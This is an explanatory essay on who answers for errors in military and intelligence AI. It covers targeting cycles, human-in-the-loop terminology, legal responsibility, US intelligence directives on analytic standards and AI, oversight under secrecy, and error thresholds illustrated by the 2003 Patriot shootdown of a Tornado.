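# Who answers when automated analysis is wrong: human accountability in military and mission-critical AI

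## What it means for a person to answer for a machine's analysis

Human accountability in military AI is the principle that a person, not a machine, answers for what an armed force does with a computer's output. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, identify objects in imagery and propose targets. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, gives examples from Gaza, Ukraine and the US-led air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Media reports cited by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attribute much of the pace of strikes in Iran to the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform. Governments that use such tools say that a named person remains answerable for the result, usually someone with a security clearance. The value of that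 assurance depends on what the person can find out before acting and what happens to them if the output is false.

In a hypothetical case, software that scans satellite and drone images labels a food warehouse as a military depot. An analyst accepts the label, a lawyer finds a strike lawful, a commander approves it, and an aircraft destroys the building. Each of these people can truthfully say that the false information came from another source.

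### From the sensor to the order

Most of the steps between collecting an image and dropping a bomb are older than the software. According to Georgia Tech (2026), the US military refined how it gathers intelligence, analyses targets, weighs options for attack and assesses bomb damage through decades of trial and error. American doctrine organises this work into a six-step joint targeting cycle. *The End of the Loop*, by the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026), lists the steps as the commander's objectives, target development, the matching of weapons to targets, the commander's decision, the attack and the assessment afterwards. There is also a compressed version for targets that appear without warning.

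The choices behind a use of force begin well before the force itself, which comes late in the cycle. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study by Blanchard and Bruun (2025) for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, points out that designers may decide on general target types long before anyone deploys a system. Those decisions may therefore have shaped the depot label before the analyst sees it.

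The history of a machine's analysis begins with its sensors. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, a 2024 essay by Arthur Holland Michel, gives the example of an infrared satellite feed, which carries no information about colour. If colour would have distinguished a food warehouse from a depot, nobody who works with that feed later can recover it. Developers then train the software on labelled examples. They know, or could know, how many civilian warehouses with trucks at the door were in their training set, but they can't know every place where an army will later use the software, and its assumptions may not hold there. Holland Michel describes a system that treats people digging beside a road at night as insurgents planting bombs, though road crews in some hot countries work at night because it is cooler. Testing catches some of these problems, but Human Rights Watch notes that simulations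 and trials give only a partial picture of how such systems fail. Formal proofs of reliability are also hard to apply to them.

The analyst is the first person who could check whether the label is correct. He or she can look at the image again, confirm its date, search for other intelligence about the building and reject the label. But the analyst usually can't find out why the software produced it. Human Rights Watch separates several causes of this problem, which need different remedies. The model may leave no readable trace of its reasoning. The user may have no information about the data that went in. Sensors, classifiers and screens may interact in ways that no single component reveals. Two other causes would remain even with a better model. Secrecy rules or a supplier's trade secrets may bar access, and the unit may have provided no time, training or paperwork for a check.

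Even a well-designed button for rejecting outputs helps much less with missed detections than with false alarms. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Target Workbench, an application that shows targeting officers possible civilians detected by AI. An officer can confirm or reject each detection, and the result can then go into the check for likely civilian harm. This lets the officer reject false alarms, but if the software misses a family, there is no detection on the screen to reject.

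The lawyer asks whether the object is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, but mostly depends on the file for the facts. If the file mistakenly describes a food warehouse as a depot, careful legal reasoning won't reveal the error. In the words of Human Rights Watch, the decision-maker is applying the law to "a representation of the situation" that he or she cannot test.

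The commander has the most power over what happens next and can demand a second source, delay, or refuse, but may have seen less of the raw material than anyone else involved. The aircrew may get a last look at the building, but one warehouse looks like another from the air.

These approvals add layers of protection only if each reviewer checks something new. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each catch half of all false labels. If they work from separate evidence, about 12 false labels in 100 get past all three. If the lawyer and the commander rely on the analyst's reading, 50 do, even though the file still carries three signatures.

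Faster targeting leaves less time to check a machine's analysis. British forces trialled a prototype targeting system, Project ASGARD, in Estonia in 2025, and its backers said it cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that a military that shortens its own time for verification cannot then use lack of time as a defence. This legal position seems sound for planned attacks on buildings, but it is harder to apply when the enemy's actions dictate how quickly forces must respond.

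### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

Officials usually describe the person's place in such a process in terms of a "loop", meaning a decision cycle. With a human in the loop, the system's output takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the output or supervises the system.

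The depot software is a decision-support system, which analyses data and makes recommendations but formally leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun see the practical difference in how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it will attack unless something prevents it. The same mistake in a decision-support system kills only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Armed forces emphasize the person's role because he or she is the safeguard that distinguishes a decision-support system from an autonomous weapon.

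The same hardware can serve as a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on how it is used. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that an operator who passively approves every recommendation has turned a decision-support system into something close to an autonomous weapon, even if nobody has changed the mode.

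DiNapoli would drop the loop vocabulary, partly because whether a person is in the loop depends on where one draws it. His example is a car whose cruise control adjusts speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but the same driver is on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. His other objection, which is more important here, is that the phrase sets no minimum for what the person must know or be able to do. He cites the US Army's C-RAM gun, which tracks and shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator described the role as pressing a button to authorise the weapon. Some critics consider that operator out of the loop.

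DiNapoli gives nine reasons to put a person in the loop, borrowed from the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. These include correcting errors, slowing the process down, lending it legitimacy, preserving a job, and taking the blame. Only some of these roles require the person to be able to check the analysis, for instance to tell a warehouse from a depot. An army could therefore keep a human in every loop whose only role is to take the blame.

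### Four meanings of "accountable"

When a spokesman says that a human remains accountable, he may mean that someone caused the error, had a duty to catch it, must explain it, or will be punished or made to pay compensation. These four descriptions can apply to four different people, or to nobody.

In a naval accident that involved no AI, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017, and ten sailors died. According to DiNapoli, the ship was running its fairly new touch-screen system for steering and thrust in a backup mode that let one control station take the steering from another without consent. Control passed by accident from the helm to a neighbouring station. The confused crew tried to get it back, and the ship turned into the tanker's path.

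The Navy's investigation blamed the McCain collision on the crew's mistakes in operating the system, complacency and poor knowledge of their equipment. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design had made those mistakes more likely. Both findings can be true. The duty to catch the problem lay partly with the watch on the bridge and partly with those who designed, bought and introduced the screens and trained people to use them. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer responsible for training on the system with dereliction of duty. When the news outlet ProPublica, on which DiNapoli relies, reported on the case in 2019, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology had faced any known consequences. M. C. Elish, a researcher on technology and society, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes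 the blame for the failure of a system that he or she barely controlled. The McCain is an imperfect example because the crew made errors of their own, but the Navy charged only people on the ship.

Accountability in the strict sense is the obligation to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences for it. Liability is narrower, and means being legally bound to accept punishment or pay compensation for harm. In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems), the ethicist Reed starts from the claim that when someone is killed, people must be able to call other people, not a device, to a reckoning. A reckoning in her sense requires someone who can give reasons. The commander in the depot case could explain why he trusted the process but may be unable to explain the label.

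Legal responsibility also has two parts, according to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), another SIPRI study. The law prescribes what people must do before and during an attack, and it determines whom to hold responsible for a violation afterwards. The study found that states had argued at length about the first part and paid less attention to the second. A promise to keep a human in the loop concerns only the first part, but the bereaved will ask who is responsible.

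### The state, the individual and the software

Two bodies of law provide most of the rules for assigning responsibility after the fact. International criminal law applies to individuals, and only to serious violations that amount to war crimes. Guilt depends on what the accused intended or knew, and lawyers still dispute whether recklessness is enough. The law of state responsibility applies to the country. Its standard text is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles don't bind states as a treaty would, but most lawyers treat them as a statement of customary law, which applies to every state.

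A state is responsible when conduct breaches one of its international obligations and the law attributes that conduct to the state, as it does with the acts of soldiers. Bo and colleagues stress that these rules do not themselves require a soldier to have been at fault, though a particular obligation may. In the warehouse example, the analyst, the lawyer and the commander may all have honestly believed it was a depot, so that no court could convict any of them of a war crime. The state may still have broken its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, for instance because nobody in its forces had arranged for a second source. It would then owe reparation even though no individual was guilty. There may also be no breach, since an honest mistake is not automatically unlawful.

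Pacholska, a legal scholar at the Asser Institute in The Hague, concludes that military AI raises difficulties for individual responsibility but no unique ones for state responsibility. Berenice Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, treats the two as parallel and complementary. State responsibility gives victims a party to bring claims against, but it doesn't identify the person who should have stopped the strike. If the state pays compensation, the people who chose and approved the software may still face no consequences. State responsibility can also be difficult to prove. Bo and colleagues note that when many people shape a system's behaviour, it may be hard to establish when and where an agent of the state committed the breach, although digital logs could help an investigator.

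The states in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". A program has no property or liberty to lose. Holland Michel argues in Just Security that if machines can't apply the law by being right, they can't break it by being wrong, so people should stop saying that the machine got it wrong. This is a fair warning against excuses, but engineers still need a word for a false output, and calling the depot label an error doesn't accuse anyone. If the humans fail to catch the mistake, he writes, "they (or someone) should be held accountable", but each candidate he considers is hard to hold accountable: an operator unaware of the software's hidden assumptions, designers protected from liability, and leaders whom a court martial is unlikely to try. Some philosophers and lawyers call the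 result a responsibility gap.

Three questions test whether the promise of human accountability holds in a particular case. The first is who could have caught the error. That person must have had the information, time and authority to stop the strike, which requires more than a signature.

Every labelling system makes mistakes, and somebody decides how many to accept, even if only by fielding the system without asking how many it makes. Suppose an area holds 10,000 buildings, 50 of them depots. Software that finds 45 of the depots and mislabels 1 per cent of the other buildings as depots will produce about 145 depot labels, roughly 100 of them false. Its maker could truthfully advertise it as 99 per cent accurate. Whoever lets such labels go forward with only a brief check has made a decision about the people in those 100 buildings, possibly months before an analyst sees the labels.

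Answering for a machine's analysis can also mean bearing the consequences when it is wrong. These can include a reprimand, a trial, a lost career, a payment to the victims or a cancelled contract, and they fall on different people. If a government keeps its inquiry secret, outsiders may be unable to tell whether there were any consequences.

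## Intelligence analysis: the case for a cleared analyst who signs

American intelligence agencies can make one of the better cases that a person answers for a machine's analysis. Their analysts are cleared, meaning the government has vetted them and authorised them to see classified information. They can often consult the secret sources behind a report, and they work to published standards that grew out of a failure involving no AI.

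### The 2002 estimate and Directive 203

In October 2002 the US intelligence community issued an estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March, and inspectors found neither stockpiles of those weapons nor an active nuclear programme. The estimate's claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories had rested largely on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence was handling. American analysts had the clearances to read his reports, but the CIA had not questioned him and the analysts could not test his reliability.

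The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) drew on interviews with hundreds of experts and made 74 recommendations. The Washington Times (2005) reported that the commission's nine members called the agencies' information "dead wrong" but found that the Bush administration had not distorted it. They also acknowledged that American intelligence on North Korea and Iran was not much better, according to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*. Cleared analysts were on both sides of the argument at the time, since the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the estimate's nuclear judgment.

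Before the commission reported, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which also responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Act created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies. The director's office, ODNI, must make a person or unit responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is objective, politically independent, based on all available sources and properly argued. Finished intelligence is analysis written for a decision-maker, rather than a raw report of what a source said.

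ODNI wrote this duty into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. The revised directive, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine rules of "tradecraft", or professional method. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments, consider other explanations, and say when a judgment has changed from earlier reports. The remaining rules cover relevance to the reader, clear argument, accuracy and the use of visual material.

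The rule on uncertainty assigns a range of probabilities to each expression that an analyst may use:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
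| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst who calls 100 events "likely", and uses the word correctly, will be wrong about 20 to 45 of them. One false judgment therefore doesn't show that the analyst did anything wrong. The same is true of software, but its "likely" has no such meaning until someone has compared many of its outputs with what happened.

Analysts who state their confidence in a judgment must keep it separate from the probability of the event. An analyst may think a coup very likely but have little confidence in that view because it rests on one colonel's account. The directive doesn't define levels of confidence, and agencies have used the terms inconsistently.

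Each agency must review its own products against the standards. ODNI runs a wider programme of reviews and prepares the findings for Congress, and an ombuds confidentially hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. The agencies use the results mainly to improve training. In *The ODNI Rating Scale*, Tim van Gelder (2019) questioned whether the scoring method was reliable or valid, and noted that the document describing it did not appear to be public. A good score also does not mean that the analysis was true. The rule on accuracy requires the best judgment possible on the information available, so an honest, well-argued report can satisfy it and still be false.

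### What Directive 505 adds for AI

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as Directive 505, covers AI that the agencies develop, buy or use. Avril Haines, then the director, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. ODNI later amended it to fit the new president's executive orders but kept the clauses on accountability.

Under the most important clause, intelligence personnel "shall remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that draw on AI. Staff must be able to review, challenge and reject a system's findings "when appropriate". They must also understand the appropriate use of each system and are accountable for keeping to it. When AI has produced or substantially influenced data, agencies must tell the recipients, for instance with a watermark, unless operations, security or the protection of sources prevents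 it.

Directive 505 makes "personnel" accountable in general and requires each agency to set up a process for identifying who is accountable when a system's output is inaccurate. It doesn't require anyone's signature. Whether a particular analyst answers for an error therefore depends on internal procedures that are mostly not public.

The directive also sets no maximum error rate. Each agency approves systems for its own uses, decides how often to retest them and audits its own results. It can waive minimum safeguards, though it must report the waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days. An agency's management therefore mostly decides the error tolerance, meaning the rate and kind of error that those in charge accept before acting on an output. An analyst who later uses the system inherits that decision.

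### The CIA's first AI-generated report

The CIA plans to build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, described the plan on 9 April 2026 at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. The tools would draft key judgments, edit text and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, but Ellis said, "It won't do the thinking for our analysts."

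That reassurance is hard to reconcile with the list of tasks. Key judgments are the main conclusions of a report, and a busy official may read little else. If software drafts them, the analyst starts from an answer and has to find reasons to reject it.

Ellis also said that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts conflict on how much people contributed to it. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described a document with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, called it "fully autonomous". But SCSP, which hosted the conference, called it "AI-assisted" in its summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*.

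It is also unclear what kind of report this was. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a commentator's account of the speech, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the branch of the CIA that recruits and runs spies. If that is right, the report may have been a write-up of what a source said rather than finished analysis, and Directive 203, which governs analytic products, may not have applied to it. None of these outlets reported the report's subject or who, if anyone, approved it.

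Public statements about analysts' sign-off are similarly vague. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) says humans "would still be looped into the process", but those are the reporter's words. The Decoder reports that Ellis said people would keep making the important decisions. Neither statement is a rule that a named analyst must approve every AI-assisted product, though the CIA may well have such a rule internally.

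Ellis said that within a decade the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" and officers would manage teams of AI agents. Legal Tech Monitor describes this as a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. Analysts would no longer have to approve each product.

### The argument for cleared personnel

Officials seldom explain in full why a cleared analyst is the right person to answer for AI. Directive 505 simply assigns the responsibility. CIA director John Ratcliffe told a technology conference in June 2026 that "only people can decide which path to follow", according to his prepared remarks (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). At the April conference, Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, argued for keeping a human in the loop so that analysts can experiment without exposing policymakers to unrefined outputs.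 Bruce Frost, who also spoke there and recently retired from the CIA, is now a vice president at the AI vendor Rhombus Power, according to SCSP.

Contractors make a similar case. CACI sells technology and the work of cleared staff to intelligence agencies. It introduces *How AI Is Transforming the Intelligence Cycle*, an interview with its executive Ron Carback, with the claim that AI is "nothing without the human in the loop". Carback says, "Let the human be the decision maker." CACI gains if agencies keep people in analyst posts, which is a reason to check the argument but doesn't make it wrong. Carback doesn't mention clearances, although the people who do this work for his customers generally need them.

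The full argument has to be put together from these statements and the rules. In a hypothetical example, software reads 400 intercepted messages and drafts a judgment that a factory very likely makes missile parts.

The first reason to have a cleared analyst sign is that only someone with the right clearance may open the messages behind the report and discover that most of them repeat one trader's rumour. The official who receives the report usually can't open them. Martin's *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" because they can't inspect an enemy's missiles or sit in on a terrorist group's planning themselves.

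The analyst also has duties that an outside consultant or a piece of software lacks, such as following the analytic standards and keeping the sources secret. The agency knows the analyst's name, so an investigator can find the person who accepted the draft about the factory and ask why. If the answer is bad enough, the analyst may lose the clearance, and with it the job and eligibility for most similar jobs, or even be prosecuted.

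The remaining step is knowing the mission. An experienced analyst knows what the reader wants to do with the judgment. "Very likely" may be good enough to justify taking more satellite photographs of the factory, but not bombing it.

If all these steps hold, the cleared analyst has the means to find the error, a reason to look for it and something to lose by not looking. Few other people who could be held accountable have all three. An outside auditor may know more about AI but can't read the messages, and the software's developers may never learn what its users did with the result.

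### Access is not the same as checking

The argument is strongest on access, because people can't compare a summary with sources they aren't allowed to see. But an analyst with permission to open 400 messages may not read them all. At two minutes each, that would take more than 13 hours. If the software misread one message, an analyst who reads a random 40 has a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. Agencies buy such tools largely to save those hours, and a thorough check would use them up again.

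Existing sourcing rules were meant to keep analysts close to the evidence. Under Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, descriptions of intelligence sources must come from the source documents, and an analyst who substantially changes a description must say so and explain why. An analyst who copies the description from an AI summary can't know whether the software has made such a change. Directive 505 requires agencies to keep AI inputs and outputs traceable only "to the maximum extent practicable".

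A clearance measures trustworthiness rather than skill. The American government grants clearances under 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as allegiance, foreign ties, debt, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of secrets. None tests whether someone can spot a fabricated citation or a misread message. Vetting would not have helped with Curveball, since both the analysts who believed his reports and those who doubted them had passed it.

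Defenders can reply that nobody relies on vetting alone. Directive 203 requires annual training in the analytic standards, and Directive 505 requires agency heads to ensure that their workforce has suitable AI skills. That is fair, but it changes the argument, because the safeguard is then a trained analyst with enough time, and the clearance only makes that analyst eligible for access.

Training may also do little against automation bias, the tendency to disregard contrary evidence and follow a machine's output or miss what it fails to flag. A researcher at the National Intelligence University discussed related problems in a June 2026 essay in the CIA's journal. She argues that generative AI affects analysis at an earlier stage than older tools did. A better satellite gave analysts more to think about, while a language model can suggest how to frame the question and which hypotheses to consider.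 The analyst may then weigh those hypotheses carefully without noticing that the right one is missing.

Her essay describes other ways an analyst's judgment may suffer. Analysts may give confident, well-organised text more weight than it deserves, and busy ones may accept it uncritically. Models may push everyone towards the most common interpretation, although the standards call for alternatives. Junior analysts may also have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach them to judge evidence. If so, the agencies could run out of experienced reviewers because they are no longer training new ones.

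These are arguments from psychology and experience, and the essay reports no experiment of its own. It also overstates the case that AI "cannot think". Part of its evidence comes from asking language models whether they can reason, and their answers are poor evidence either way. The practical worry doesn't depend on that point, because a system with no understanding could still steer an analyst towards the wrong question.

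AI also makes the standards a weaker test of human work. Before language models, a draft that described its sources, used the right probability terms and discussed two alternatives gave some evidence that an analyst had thought about them. Software can now produce all of these features in seconds, and the CIA plans to use it to compare drafts with the standards too. A report could therefore pass every formal check with very little human thought.

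The essay's remedies go further than Directive 505. It recommends that analysts separate the AI's contributions from their own and disclose the prompts they used, whereas the directive only requires a notice that AI had a substantial influence. It also recommends using several models, protecting formal dissent, keeping audit logs, and conducting a review when AI-derived judgments lead to mistakes.

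Better records might make AI-assisted analysis easier to check than traditional analysis. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the hypotheses an analyst rejected and the doubts about a source usually don't accompany the finished document. Software could log each step, so a reviewer could see that the analyst spent four seconds on the factory judgment or never opened a single message. But the log would include the analyst's reasons only if the analyst wrote them down.

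Intelligence agencies are under strong pressure not to slow down for any of this. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the agencies may become obsolete if they don't change how they work. Ratcliffe told his audience that the CIA would take "smart risks" and correct its course along the way. Buying a new technology across the agency used to take up to 24 months, followed by at least nine months of security assessment. Ratcliffe wants to complete most purchases within six months. An analyst who doubts a new tool may therefore be doubting something the director wants everyone to use.

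### What the sanctions punish

Analysts can lose their clearance or go to prison, but mostly for failures other than wrong judgments. American criminal law punishes people who disclose secrets without permission or lie to investigators, but an honest misjudgment by a civilian analyst is not a crime. Analysts in uniform can be charged with dereliction of duty, as a chief petty officer was after the McCain collision, but prosecutors would have to show more than a wrong conclusion. Directives 203 and 505 impose duties on agencies and their staff but set no penalty for a false judgment.

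The arrangement has a sound reason. Directive 203 warns analysts not to avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. If an agency punished every error, its analysts would soon report that everything had a roughly even chance. It would be fairer to sanction analysts for skipping a check they had the time and information to make. Directive 505 allows for this, since it holds staff accountable for using each system appropriately. But such a sanction would work only if agencies defined the required check in advance.

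Consequences tend to fall on the reports rather than the analysts who wrote them, as a recent enforcement of the standards shows. In February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered 19 products withdrawn or substantially revised, which the CIA (2026) said had failed to meet tradecraft standards or to stay independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, which the president appoints, had picked them out of hundreds of reports from the previous decade, and an internal review led by Ellis agreed. The CIA released three of them in redacted form, dating from 2015, 2020 and 2021. It named no author and mentioned no penalty in its announcement.

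The CIA didn't attribute these faults to AI, and critics may suspect that an administration was disowning analysis it disliked. Either way, the agency corrected the documents up to 11 years after issuing them. If officials had relied on a false statement in one of them, the correction would probably have come too late.

A traceable name is useful mainly to people inside the agency. William Martin, the counterintelligence analyst whose article describes intelligence as delegation, writes under a pen name. Analysts in that field have good reasons to do so, but an outsider would have no way to hold him to account for a judgment. Accountability is also difficult for large reports because many people write and review them. The 2002 estimate came from several agencies, and no single analyst was responsible for all of it.

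An analyst's knowledge of the mission also has limits. The analyst who judges that the factory very likely makes missile parts may know that the first reader wants more photographs. Two years later, a targeting officer may find the same judgment in a database and use it for a strike. The analyst is still the named author, but the officer has put the judgment to a more serious use without asking whether the evidence was good enough. Even an analyst who spots a problem may be ignored.

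### The double black box

If cleared analysts miss an error, outsiders can rarely correct it, because the evidence is secret. In her book *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks (2025) argues that AI makes this old difficulty worse. A podcast about the book, also called *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), explains that the outer box is the secrecy around national security work and the inner one is an AI system whose reasoning people can't readily understand. If the software assesses a factory, for example, a journalist can't find out what it concluded, while a cleared analyst can but may not know why it reached that conclusion.

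Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, is concerned more with democratic oversight than with single errors. In her essay for Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she argues that overseers already struggle to find out whether secret activities are lawful and whether policies are good, and that they will now also have to work out whether an AI tool complied with the law.

The main reply is that some overseers can see classified work. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government agencies, have staff with clearances and can demand documents and interview the analysts. The intelligence committees of Congress can hold closed hearings and receive the findings of ODNI's product reviews. Directive 505 requires agencies to make their AI systems auditable, to register their models in a central inventory and to let users report problems. An inspector could obtain the factory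 report, the 400 messages, the software's test results and the name of the person who approved it, which a court or newspaper could rarely do.

These overseers can do a lot once they know where to look. In July 2004 the Senate intelligence committee, which had access to the classified record, found that most of the major judgments in the Iraq estimate overstated the underlying reporting or lacked support in it. The finding came 21 months after the estimate and more than a year after the invasion.

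Errors that lead to a war eventually attract investigators. A false judgment about one factory may not, especially if the bombing destroys the evidence or the victims never learn why it was targeted. Overseers then depend on an analyst who reports the problem or an audit that happens to include the case. The agency runs the audits, and its own personnel check the results. Deeks doesn't consider oversight hopeless, but she expects it to require creativity and several partial remedies.

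The agencies could adopt some of those remedies without revealing sources. They could publish how many AI-assisted products they withdrew in a year, how often analysts rejected a system's drafts and how many safeguard waivers they issued. The CIA's release of three redacted reports in February 2026 shows that it can expose its own faulty work when its director wants to. Two months later Ellis publicly disclosed the existence of the first AI-generated report, but press accounts of his speech include neither the report's text nor the name of anyone who would answer for it.

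## Air defence and nuclear warning: how the mission sets the tolerated error

An intelligence analyst can call a judgment "very likely" and leave the reader to decide what to do. The crew of an air-defence battery has to judge whether an approaching object is hostile and also decide whether to fire, sometimes within a minute. How sure the crew should be before firing depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

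In *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together*, Bellotti (2021), who at the time ran engineering teams at the military AI software company Rebellion Defense, argued that the acceptable level of risk on a battlefield differs from that on a suburban delivery round. Ten mistakes in 100 missile launches would be disastrous, she wrote, even though 90 per cent accuracy may sound impressive. She recommended an "error budget", the number of errors an operation can absorb in a given period before the mission is in danger.

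An error budget is more useful than a percentage alone, but it can still add together mistakes with very different consequences, such as a crew shooting down an airliner and a crew letting a missile reach a barracks. Engineers can usually make one of these mistakes rarer only by making the other more common.

### The threshold for firing

Decision theory offers a simple rule for weighing the two errors. Let p be the probability that a track (a moving object on the radar screen) is hostile. Let W be the harm from a wrong engagement, in which the crew fires at a friendly or civilian aircraft, and M the harm from a miss, in which the crew holds fire against a real attacker.

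If the crew fires, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it holds fire, the expected cost is pM. Firing is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p)W < pM, or equivalently p > W / (W + M).

When both mistakes would do equal harm, the threshold is 0.5, so the crew should fire if the track is more likely than not to be hostile. If a wrong engagement would kill 10 people and a miss would kill 20, the threshold falls to about 0.33, and the crew should fire on some tracks that are probably harmless. If a wrong engagement would do 99 times as much harm as a miss, the crew needs to be 99 per cent sure that the track is hostile.

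Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so the rule can be used without putting a value on a life, but someone still has to judge how much worse one loss is than the other. The rule also assumes that the crew has only two options and that its shot will hit. If waiting 20 seconds would produce better evidence at little risk, the crew should often wait, whatever the threshold.

### Why most alarms can be false

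The crew also needs a good estimate of p, and the accuracy of its equipment doesn't provide one. Suppose real targets are rare, as the depots were, and software monitors 100,000 tracks, of which 100 are hostile. It detects 99 per cent of the hostile tracks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 99 hostile tracks and 999 harmless ones, so about 9 per cent of its 1,098 alarms will be correct. Software that never raised an alarm would be 99.9 per cent accurate but would miss all 100 hostile tracks.

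The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all tracks that are hostile. The same software gives very different alarms in different skies:

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

If an alarm has a 9 per cent chance of being right, a crew should fire on it alone only if a miss would do more than ten times as much harm as a wrong engagement. Otherwise the crew needs more evidence. If a second sensor with the same error rates also flagged the track, the probability would rise to about 91 per cent, provided the two sensors' errors were independent. If the same electronic interference fools both sensors, the second alarm adds no information and the probability is still 9 per cent.

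### Patriot, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries had the job of stopping ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, they had no assigned role against aircraft, though crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths.

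Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) counted 11 engagements by American units, so 18 per cent were against the wrong target. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, so there was roughly one error per 20,000 flights. Both rates are correct, but a crew about to fire needs the first, because it measures how often a decision to fire is wrong.

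The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1. If the software had misread one flight in 1,000 as a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. There were far more opportunities for error than flights, because some 60 batteries could each observe many of the same flights.

On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The RAF's Board of Inquiry found that the programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat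 from Iraq. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met the programmed criteria.

The crew had about one minute to decide. It interrogated the track with its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery had not loaded the codes for another IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft because its flight path was changing.

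A missing IFF reply is strong evidence of an enemy only if friendly aircraft nearly always reply. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The missing reply was therefore weaker evidence than the crew's training had led them to believe.

US Central Command emphasized the Tornado's faulty IFF. Its investigators found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the IFF fault was a contributory factor, but it also listed the classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, none of which the crew had chosen.

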